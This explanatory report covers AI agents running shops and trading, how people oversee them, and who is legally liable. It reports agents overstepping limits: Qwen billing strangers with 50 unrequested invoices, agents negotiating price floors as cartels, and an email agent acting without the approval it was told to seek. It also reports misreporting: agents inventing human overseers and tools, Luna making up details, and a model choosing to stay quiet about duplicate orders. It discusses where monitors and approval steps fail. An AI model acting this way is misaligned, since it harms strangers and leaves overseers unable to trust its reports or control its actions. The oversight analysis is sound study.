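| Anthropic's office shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs | A person, for every purchase | Andon Labs staff | Staff of both companies; monitoring agents |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Luna; Andon Labs for significant purchases | Shop employees; Andon Labs for the lease and the dismissal | Monitoring software; Andon Labs staff |
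| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Mona; any limit is unknown | Baristas | Andon Labs staff; baristas |
| HurumoAI | Evan Ratliff | Unclear | The agents; one intern | Ratliff |
| Bottleneck Labs' tests | Bottleneck Labs | The agents, up to their balance | The agents | Bottleneck Labs, after complaints |
| Skyfall's businesses | Skyfall | The agents, within Skyfall's rules | The agents | Software that checks the rules; Skyfall |
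| Alpha Arena | Nof1 | The models | The harness and the exchange | Nobody stepped in |
| Claude portfolio | Lopez-Lira's team | Lopez-Lira's team | Lopez-Lira, by one account | Lopez-Lira's team |

People set the goal in every case. Bottleneck Labs' tests and Alpha Arena came closest to being fully AI-run, since nobody had to approve a purchase or a trade. The Claude portfolio was the furthest from that because Alejandro Lopez-Lira's team controlled the investment process.

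Andon Market is somewhere in between. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease. But Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*, which quotes him, adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. How much this restricts Luna depends on what counts as significant, since most of a gift shop's orders would exceed $50 but almost none would exceed $5,000.

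In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna claimed that it ran the shop from day to day, while Leah Stamm of Andon Labs approved certain spending and the "Board" signed off on new opening hours, large investments and policy changes. It also said that Stamm had told it early on to stop deferring every decision. If so, part of the overseers' job was to get the agent to make decisions it was already allowed to make.

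This account is weak evidence. Luna told NBC News why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to say that the shop sold no tea. It later told Sherwood News that tea had some of the shop's healthier profit margins. The shop may have started selling tea between the two interviews, but Luna's email also said that it had a problem with making up plausible details under pressure.

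Some of Andon Labs' vending agents invented human overseers. One, based on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, claimed that a pricing team reviewed every price change, and made up four names when Petersson asked who was on it. Another, based on GPT-5, described a tool it didn't have, which filled an Amazon basket and then waited for a person to click the final button. So an operator can't rely on an agent's own account of how closely people control it.

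### How Andon Labs watches its agents

In August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users. The agents produced more reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another than staff could read in full, so staff used other language models to help.

"Oversight agents" ran alongside the shopkeepers and reported obvious misconduct as it happened. To save money, they read only short, overlapping stretches of the record, so they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. For instance, if a shopkeeper told a customer that an order was on its way, the evidence might be outside the stretch they were reading. A reasoning model therefore periodically read much longer stretches to look for problems that develop slowly. A daily scheduled message also prompted each agent to reflect on its goals and actions.

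Andon Market has a similar arrangement. According to News Anyway, software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in by sending a Slack message. Luna can also ask the Board for help, as it did when a checkout tool broke.

In the cases that Andon Labs describes, people seem to have caught more problems than the software did. One vending agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, on behalf of a customer who claimed to have $1 million, but a human reviewer stopped it. Another agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each after mistaking a customer for an Andon Labs employee. It never bought any, because a person had to complete every purchase.

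A third agent announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck and $50 of store credit. It estimated that the goods it had sold for a total of $40 would cost about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs for guidance only after somebody questioned whether it could afford the promotion, and then cancelled orders. Andon Labs found that a reminder about profit, from its staff or a well-meaning customer, often corrected an agent's behavior. Even so, none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

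At Andon Market, errors went on for much longer. Luna tolerated one employee's lateness for months and took about two weeks to complete a sale of two mugs. The monitoring software may have had nothing to report in either case, because it compares Luna's conduct with the instructions from Andon Labs. Tolerating lateness or answering a customer slowly is bad management but may not break any of those instructions, and the attendance rules were in a handbook that Luna had written itself.

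People must have known about some of these problems. The founders say they are "monitoring every interaction", according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs' staff had probably warned the late employee themselves. They may have held back to see what Luna would do. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it means Andon Market can't show how well the same tools would work for an owner who wanted every problem fixed quickly.

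The published logs don't show how many alerts the software raised, how many were false alarms or how fast anyone responded. Without those numbers, nobody outside Andon Labs can work out what share of Luna's errors the software caught, or whether both the software and the staff missed any serious ones.

Relying on people also causes trouble when they are unavailable. Andon Labs' staff handled the vending machines' refunds by hand. When they didn't respond for more than 30 minutes one evening while customers were waiting, the AI chief executive wrote at length about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and created a series of practically meaningless notes and tasks. Luna told Sherwood News that it works at night, when a human owner would be asleep. But it can then do only tasks that need no approval, unless someone at Andon Labs is awake to give it.

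### How much can one person check?

Saul, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that ran an iPhone app with 66 users for Bottleneck Labs, made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours. If a person took 30 seconds to check each call, checking them all would take 9.4 hours, more than a full working day. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that would cost $282, nearly three times as much as Saul spent.

The operator could check fewer calls. If 5% of them are costly or hard to undo, a person could think about each one for three minutes. Alternatively, a person could spend 30 seconds on each of a random 10% of all calls after they have taken effect.

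| Method | Calls checked | Time | Would it stop one bad payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,129 | 9.4 hours | Yes, if the reviewer is still paying attention |
| Approve costly or irreversible actions | 56 | 2.8 hours | Yes, if payments are on the list |
| Check a random tenth afterwards | 113 | 0.9 hours | No, and it would find the payment only one time in ten |

Sampling is much better at finding repeated misconduct than one-off misconduct. If each of Qwen's 50 unrequested invoices had had a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, the chance of missing all of them would have been only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But even if someone had checked the sample continuously, about ten invoices would typically have gone out before the reviewer saw one. An approval step would have stopped the first invoice, and most reviewers would then not have needed to read the other 49.

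Approving only the important actions therefore looks like the best of the three, but the operator has to predict which actions are important. A price change costs nothing and is quick to reverse, so most owners would let an agent make one alone. Yet the $1 Happy Hour was a price change, and it led the agent to promise goods worth almost half a million dollars. Andon Labs was safe because those promises could not lead to purchases without a person's involvement. A shop open to the public might have found it harder to cancel the orders.

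The approval rule also has to be built into the harness. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told her agent to check with her before it acted on her email. The agent followed this instruction for weeks in a test inbox, but lost it when she moved the agent to her real inbox, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. If the email software had required her click before acting, the lost instruction wouldn't have mattered.

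### How carefully do people check?

Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions may stop reading them. The best field data on this comes from coding agents, which have far more users than AI shopkeepers do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

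These figures don't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Whether this is safer depends on how many harmful actions they miss. Approval rates don't measure that, so researchers would have to plant known bad requests among the real ones and count how many of the bad ones users approve.

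Trust in the system may also make overseers less careful. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published a survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey relied on self-reports and doesn't establish that confidence made people less critical. If it did, an agent that is nearly always right would be especially hard to supervise, because its overseers would have little reason to expect the rare serious mistake.

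### Could people tell when a weaker agent represented them?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can judge an agent by its results. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude sell their unwanted belongings and buy other people's, with $100 each to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. Anthropic says it doesn't think real agents should work this way.

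Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. Participants didn't know about this difference or that only one of the all-Opus markets was real. In the real one, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

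Opus negotiated better than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, where the average price was about $20, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

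Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked their results from the four markets before they knew which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people were choosing at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in three.

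A survey of only 28 people could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the models apart. Participants' results also differed in which items they had bought and sold, and they may reasonably have cared more about getting the right lamp than about a couple of dollars. But participants could compare all four results. An owner with one agent sees only one, and so has even less chance of noticing that a better agent would have got $65 for the bike.

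Instructions gave the owners little extra control. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or, after accounting for higher asking prices, on how much they earned. It didn't significantly lower the prices they paid either. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would surely have caught the mistake if the agent had asked him first.

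Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers who work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the public might be less enthusiastic. The difference between Opus and Haiku is more trustworthy because the company assigned the models at random. It also shows why customer satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent is doing well. Overseers need to compare the agent's results with a benchmark, such as a second agent's offers, recent prices for similar goods or, for a portfolio, a market index.

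### Is the human in the loop a "mirage"?

Andon Labs' entry in the directory of its investor, Y Combinator, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." It gives no argument, but these experiments suggest a few. One person can't check everything an agent does, even in a small business. People who approve requests all day may stop thinking about them. And an owner who pays for careful checking has higher costs than a competitor who doesn't, so checking may disappear even if it works.

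Andon Labs' alternative is AI control, research that tries to prevent harm through monitoring and technical limits, even when a model is trying to misbehave. The company has a commercial interest in this view. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* reports that the company's main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models perform tasks autonomously. The company also tells investors that it is building businesses without people in the loop.

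Andon Labs does, however, use human approval in its own businesses. After the MacBook incident, it wrote that it would keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain its models and controls were robust enough. In 2026 its staff still approved Luna's significant purchases and reviewed the dismissal. Perhaps "mirage" is a prediction about a future with thousands of such shops rather than a description of one shop today.

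The claim is persuasive as an argument against having a person approve every action, but not against having one approve a few. Rejecting a plan to sell MacBooks for $5 takes a person less than a minute and saves hundreds of dollars per computer. Software might have caught this too, but Andon Labs' oversight agents often lack the context to tell whether a statement is true, and the company hasn't shown how many serious errors they miss. Until it does, removing a person's final approval of large purchases would save very little time and risk large losses.

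### Limits that work faster than people

Shares trade too fast for a person to approve each order, so regulators require software to do some of the checking. The case of Knight Capital, once one of the largest traders of US shares, is the best-known example of why.

On 1 August 2012, Knight was using new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician had forgotten to install it on the eighth, which still contained an old, disused function. Customers' orders set off that function, and the server kept sending orders to the market because it didn't record that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. A person checking those trades at 30 seconds each would have needed almost four years without a break.

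Knight had people watching. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the tool for monitoring positions relied on staff to watch it. When staff stepped in, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers.

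The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule it adopted in 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order leaves, their systems must reject it if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake because of its price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

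The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, contain more detail on how to stop a program. Firms must cap the price, value and volume of orders, and limit how many messages their systems send. They need a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, so a person has to approve the restart but not each order.

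Such rules protect brokers and markets from runaway orders, but they wouldn't protect customers like Marta, the invented nurse with the trading agent, from poor judgement. Her broker's checks should block an order for $20 million of shares, but all 1,418 trades that Qwen made in one Alpha Arena contest could have passed them, so Marta would have to set her own limits on trades per week and on losses.

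An online company could use the same kind of limit. AI Daily Digest (2026) took Bottleneck Labs' test of seven agents as an argument for human oversight and "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its job requires. The agents' bank balances limited what they could spend, but sending an invoice through Stripe costs nothing upfront, so the balances didn't limit how much they could bill strangers. If the harness had paused Qwen after its fifth invoice until a person reviewed what it was sending, 45 of the 50 invoices would not have gone out.

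## Who answers for what an AI-run business does?

The person or company that operates an AI agent answers for nearly everything it does. The agent can't own the stock it orders, employ the people it hires or pay damages, so anyone it wrongs has to turn to the operator. Holding the operator responsible works well for ordinary purchases but less well when liability depends on what somebody knew or intended. A claim against the operator is also worth little if the operator has no money.

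### Why nobody can sue the agent

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties of its own. Human beings qualify, and so do companies, because statutes give them that status. No US or EU statute gives software that status, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws that prohibit it. Even the law professor Shawn Bayern, who has looked for a way around this, writes in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that autonomous systems "are not legal persons under current law".

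US law generally treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way the user didn't foresee. Calling an AI an "agent" is therefore misleading, because in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else and who can also be liable. For example, a victim of false invoices can sue the human manager who sent them as well as the employer, but can't sue an AI manager.

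### An order, a job offer and an invoice

Suppose the agent at Quill Ltd, the invented stationery company, emails a wholesaler to order $400 of notebooks. The harness sends the message from Quill's address, and the wholesaler accepts. Under the electronic transactions law that nearly all US states have adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it, so Quill owns the notebooks and owes the wholesaler $400.

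If the agent had ordered $4,000 of notebooks, it would have broken the founders' rule that they must approve any purchase above $500. Quill would probably still have had to pay, because the wholesaler had no way of knowing about the rule.

Next, the agent offers an applicant a job at $22 an hour, and she accepts. Quill becomes her employer and owes her wages. If the agent rejects another applicant because she is pregnant, Quill is liable for the discrimination, even though a program made the choice.

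In one real case, Qwen billed strangers for audits they hadn't ordered. The strangers owed nothing, because an invoice doesn't create a debt, and anyone who had paid could have demanded the money back from the operator, Bottleneck Labs. US consumer protection law also bans deceptive business practices, whether or not anybody meant to deceive. To get a fraud conviction, however, a prosecutor has to prove that a person intended to cheat. Bottleneck Labs seems to have learned of the invoices only after they had gone out, so a conviction would be unlikely. Its legal position would have been much worse if it had seen the first invoice and left Qwen running.

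### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its AI is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

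Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers shouldn't have to check one page against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

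The ruling has limited authority because the tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia and its decisions don't bind courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no evidence about how the chatbot worked and never producing the contract terms it relied on. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today still describes it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

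Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company carelessly made a false statement and that the customer reasonably relied on it. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The ruling could help a customer who believed a wrong delivery date, but it couldn't help the reporter who forged board papers to get free snacks.

### Whose knowledge counts?

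Some claims depend on what a party knew when it made a contract. If a customer orders a laptop for $5 and knows the price must be a mistake, courts in many countries will let the shop cancel. It's harder to decide what a party knew when programs made the contract and nobody was watching, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program for about 98% of its market-making (standing ready to buy and sell). In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped receiving outside prices. The exchange was left with few orders. Its software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

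The seller was B2C2, whose trading program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few market prices to work from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and had set out to exploit that mistake. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen the fallback price to keep the software running when the market was empty. The contracts stood because he had not intended to exploit anyone's mistake.

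Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because any human trader would have recognised the mistake and it was still easy to reverse. B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning and immediately emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't bargained for a right to review the results. The ruling gives traders certainty, but it left B2C2 with about 250 times the market value of what it had sold.

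The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model may give different answers to the same email, and no programmer chose the price it offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this gap for systems that run without a human in the loop. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), the trial judge refused to treat B2C2's software as a legal agent, but he also expected the law to develop for computers that in effect have "a mind of their own".

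The majority also counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract, and this part of the ruling would transfer easily to an AI-run shop. In a simulation, Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of keeping quiet when a supplier sent the same order twice. If an operator read such a note and left the agent running, the operator would know about the policy. But operators who never opened the logs could plead ignorance, which gives them a reason not to look. Courts can weaken that incentive by asking what the operator should have known.

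### Could a company have no humans in it?

Software can't own property, but a company can, and Bayern argues that US law already lets software control one. He uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of company whose owners are known as members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
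3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

A company without members normally dissolves. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model act under which this happens after 90 days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can remove. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. If a court insisted on members, the founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Other states would probably recognise the result, because a company's internal affairs follow the law of the state that registered it.

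The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that this defeats the purpose of the statutes and that courts would refuse to let the company continue. Bayern answers that it's unclear who would bring the case. A woman who sells her house to such a company, for example, has been paid and would struggle to explain why she should get the house back. He adds that courts would have to distinguish his company from one with a single human owner who always does what the software recommends, an arrangement nobody disputes is legal.

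The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts that the technique works and finds that alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* links the technique to online businesses that take payments in digital currency and hire people for physical work. Bayern quotes the article's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting his premises. The scholars writing in Technical.ly agree that some states allow an LLC with no members, for instance after all the partners have died, but doubt legislators had AI in mind.

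Bayern has the stronger case on the wording of the statutes, while Scherer's prediction about judges is untested. In practice, a US bank has to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it, so a company with no human in control would struggle to get paid in dollars. None of the public experiments tried Bayern's technique. Even if the technique works, creditors can still sue the company, which would lose automatically if its software failed to hire a lawyer. The company would be liable but not accountable, because no person would have to explain its decisions.

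### Dismissal on an AI's advice

California lets employers dismiss most workers without giving a reason. To challenge the dismissal Luna recommended, the employee would therefore have needed a claim such as discrimination or retaliation, and would have brought it against Andon Labs.

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, wants AI to remain "a tool controlled by humans", according to his office. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading,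 the employer may not use the output.

The employer must also notify the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and name a person to contact. The worker can ask for a description of the data about them. Once a claimant shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system.

The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can seek punitive damages. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and gives workers no direct right to sue, although some may try through another state law. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).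 Under the enacted law, an agent like Luna may therefore still reject applicants without human review, though discrimination law applies.

Andon Labs would probably have met the new standard easily. The law's definition covers recommendations that assist a human decision, so it would have covered Luna's recommendation. But the staff already knew about the lateness and could have argued that they weren't relying mainly on Luna. If that argument failed, they would have needed to check the clock-in times and send a notice.

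### What counts as real human review?

Corbeels (2026) argues in *AI-Informed Dismissal* that the important question in Luna's case is who remains accountable once a recommendation becomes a dismissal. A reviewer's signature doesn't establish who is accountable if the reviewer had no real way to disagree.

SB 947 lists personnel files among the evidence a reviewer may use. But at Andon Market, Luna kept the formal lateness record and left out most of the late arrivals. A reviewer who checks an agent's advice against the agent's own notes is relying on the same source twice. To review the advice properly, the reviewer needs some evidence the agent didn't write, such as clock-in data or a conversation with the employee, and the time and authority to reject the advice.

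EU law has required something like this since 2018. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. Regulators say the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to dismiss someone may count as the decision itself if the agent's managers nearly always agree. California's more permissive law allows heavy reliance on automated results as long as somebody corroborates them.

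The EU's AI Act also classes systems for hiring, managing and dismissing workers as high-risk. Once the duties for employers begin to apply, they will have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee these systems and tell workers about them. A separate directive on platform work requires a human to decide whether to dismiss a worker or close their account. It covers businesses such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, but not a café.

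For the baristas in Stockholm, Sweden's Employment Protection Act matters more. An employer needs objective grounds for a dismissal, must warn the worker two weeks ahead if the reasons concern the worker personally, and must notify the union if the worker belongs to one. It can't base the dismissal solely on events it has known about for more than two months.

That last rule raises the same problem as Quoine. If Mona notes a barista's lateness in January and no human reads the note until April, it's unclear whether the company has known since January. If it has, the company could lose the right to act on old incidents that its agent let pass, unless a recent incident allows it to cite them too.

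### When agents fix prices

The agents in Andon Labs' simulations negotiated price floors by email. If the agents of two real shops did this, liability under US federal law would depend on whether the shops had made an agreement. A civil claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to break the law, but a criminal conviction requires intent. The emails would be excellent evidence of an agreement if a court accepted that programs can agree on their owners' behalf. It probably should, since a company that can buy inventory through an agent shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for a cartel the agent joined, but the question seems to be untested.

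Companies that charge similar prices without any agreement generally don't break US law, so the behavior of the simulated trading algorithms that learned to restrain themselves without exchanging messages probably wouldn't break it either.

US enforcement has concentrated on rivals that share pricing software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to keep rents high. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to a settlement that limits the data it can use. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. If two shops' agents both run on Claude and study competitors' prices, the agents might meet the definition of a shared algorithm, but a claimant would still have to show agreement or coercion.

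EU law is broader because it covers looser coordination as well as agreements. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines state that a company can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. Companies can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover, even if they were only negligent. In a 2016 case about a Latvian catering tender, the Court of Justice held that a company can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. If courts treat AI agents like outside contractors, an operator will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen collusion by a model that Andon Labs had publicly reported forming cartels.

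### Who pays when the operator can't?

Qwen billed strangers for about 41 times the money it started with. If its operator had been a company with no other money, anyone who paid an invoice would have recovered little once that payment was spent. Limited liability normally protects a company's owners from its debts, and courts make exceptions only in unusual cases, such as when owners treat the company's money as their own.

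The same rule affects Andon Market. The landlord can claim against Andon Labs, which signed the lease. But the shop belongs to a separate company, so a wholesaler who sold candles to the shop might have a claim only against that company. Compulsory insurance, like the kind drivers carry, would protect creditors and victims, but neither the US nor the EU requires it for AI agents.

Strangers are the most exposed. The wholesaler could have checked the shop's finances or demanded payment in advance, but the people Qwen invoiced had never chosen to deal with it. The invoices averaged $247, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. US law allows penalties of more than $50,000 for each commercial email that breaks its spam rules, but recipients can't sue under it, so they depend on a regulator to act.

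Responsibility is also hard to divide among the operator, the company that trained the model and the company that built the harness. Suppose Quill rents its harness from a supplier for $100 a month, and a faulty update removes the $500 spending limit. The agent then orders $20,000 of unreturnable pens. The wholesaler can claim the full price from Quill. If the supplier's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, Quill can recover $1,200 and has to bear the other $18,800. Quill would also need logs to prove that the harness failed, and the supplier may hold them.

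Courts and legislators have begun to let people bring claims against software suppliers as well as the businesses that use the software. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. A revised EU directive makes software makers liable, without proof of fault, for defective products released from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as money lost by paying a false invoice.

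### What the founders accept

Founders of AI-run firms have said little in public about their own liability. Playtech's *Un startup cumpără o companie ca să-i pună AI-ul director general* reports Kaheer Suleman's view that people must stay responsible to some extent, but this leaves open whether he means Skyfall's directors, its investors or whichever employee approved an action. The law is clearer, because a company that owns a business can't limit its duties to customers by calling the business autonomous.

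Andon Labs has accepted more responsibility in practice, since it is the legal employer of Luna's staff. But the shop's website calls Luna the owner, and a supplier who believed this would be seeking payment from an entity that doesn't legally exist.

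## Who answers for money that an AI invests?

A professional who uses an AI to invest a client's money owes that client the same duties as one who picks the shares personally. People who follow a chatbot's suggestion, or connect an agent to their own brokerage account, usually bear any losses themselves. In either case, an investor who wants compensation has to show that somebody broke a duty or made a false statement, not merely that the shares fell.

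### What an adviser owes a client

In the US, firms paid to advise people on investments must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state regulator. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes an adviser a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first.

The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser from putting its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must disclose conflicts of interest clearly enough for the client to understand and accept them. An adviser would break this duty if it secretly set its model to prefer funds that pay the adviser a commission.

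The duty of care requires competent, suitable advice based on a reasonable understanding of the client's finances and goals. Suppose Marta, the hypothetical nurse with $20,000, needs the money for a house deposit next year. A portfolio of five chip makers would be unsuitable for her even if the model correctly predicts that chip makers will do well over ten years.

An adviser that uses an AI still has both duties, because they concern what it owes the client, whatever tools it uses. If the adviser never asked Marta about the deposit, it can't defend itself by blaming the model for the same omission. Under an EU regulation in force since 2018, the firm is responsible for checking suitability, and using an automated system doesn't reduce that responsibility.

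### Four ways to lose $5,000

Suppose Marta loses $5,000 after an AI helps invest her money. Under US law, who answers for the loss depends on how the AI became involved.

| What Marta did | Who owes her a duty | When she might recover money |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a fund whose manager uses an AI | The fund's board; the manager owes its duty to the fund | The prospectus was misleading, or the manager broke the fund's limits |
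| Let an app copy an AI portfolio into her account | The app's registered adviser; perhaps the people who run the portfolio | The portfolio was unsuitable for her, or the advertising was false |
| Bought shares that a chatbot suggested | Probably nobody | A court treats the answer as personal advice, or the provider made false claims |
| Connected an agent to her own account | The broker, for handling her orders properly | The broker or the software failed to do what its provider had promised |

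A fund has one manager and thousands of investors, so the manager doesn't have to check whether the fund suits each investor. The manager's duty is to follow the fund's stated strategy competently. This also applies to FINQ's two funds, which Globes describes as running without any human involvement. The company that manages them still answers to the regulator.

In **copy-trading**, customers rely on both an app and the investor whose trades they copy. Autopilot, the app people used to copy the Claude portfolio, has an SEC-registered advisory company that owes its customers an adviser's duties, but the investor they copy may owe them nothing. *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a human investor whose AI-focused fund lost 67% in July 2026. About 5,000 Autopilot users were still copying his stock holdings in August, without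 the borrowing that had ruined the fund. Unless he agreed to advise them, his duties are to his own fund.

**A chatbot's suggestion** is the least settled case. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser. A list of shares that a chatbot gives to everyone resembles such a newsletter. An answer tailored to Marta's age, savings and house deposit looks much more like personal advice, but no US court seems to have ruled on whether it is.

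European regulators make a similar distinction. *Anthropic has built a Claude tool for financial advisers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that Claude will not explicitly give investment advice. But in the EU, a personal recommendation counts as advice if the provider presents it as suitable for the client, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considers that a firm can do this implicitly. Leaving out the word "suitable" may therefore not be enough to avoid giving advice. A human adviser who passes on Claude's suggestion answers to the client for it in either case.

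Dor Eligula, a co-founder of Bridgewise, told Globes that it is only a matter of time before investors sue Anthropic or Google over a losing recommendation, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the investors won. His company sells a rival product, and he didn't cite any case.

**If an agent trades in Marta's own account**, she bears most of the responsibility, because she chose the model, the instructions and the limits. A US broker that only carries out orders doesn't have to check whether they suit the customer. The trading platform eToro already lets customers connect Claude to their accounts and have it buy and sell. Hedva Ber, eToro's deputy chief executive, told Globes that AI tends to make things up, so responsibility should stay with financial firms that supervise it. A platform would probably struggle to keep that responsibility when the customer's own agent decides what to buy.

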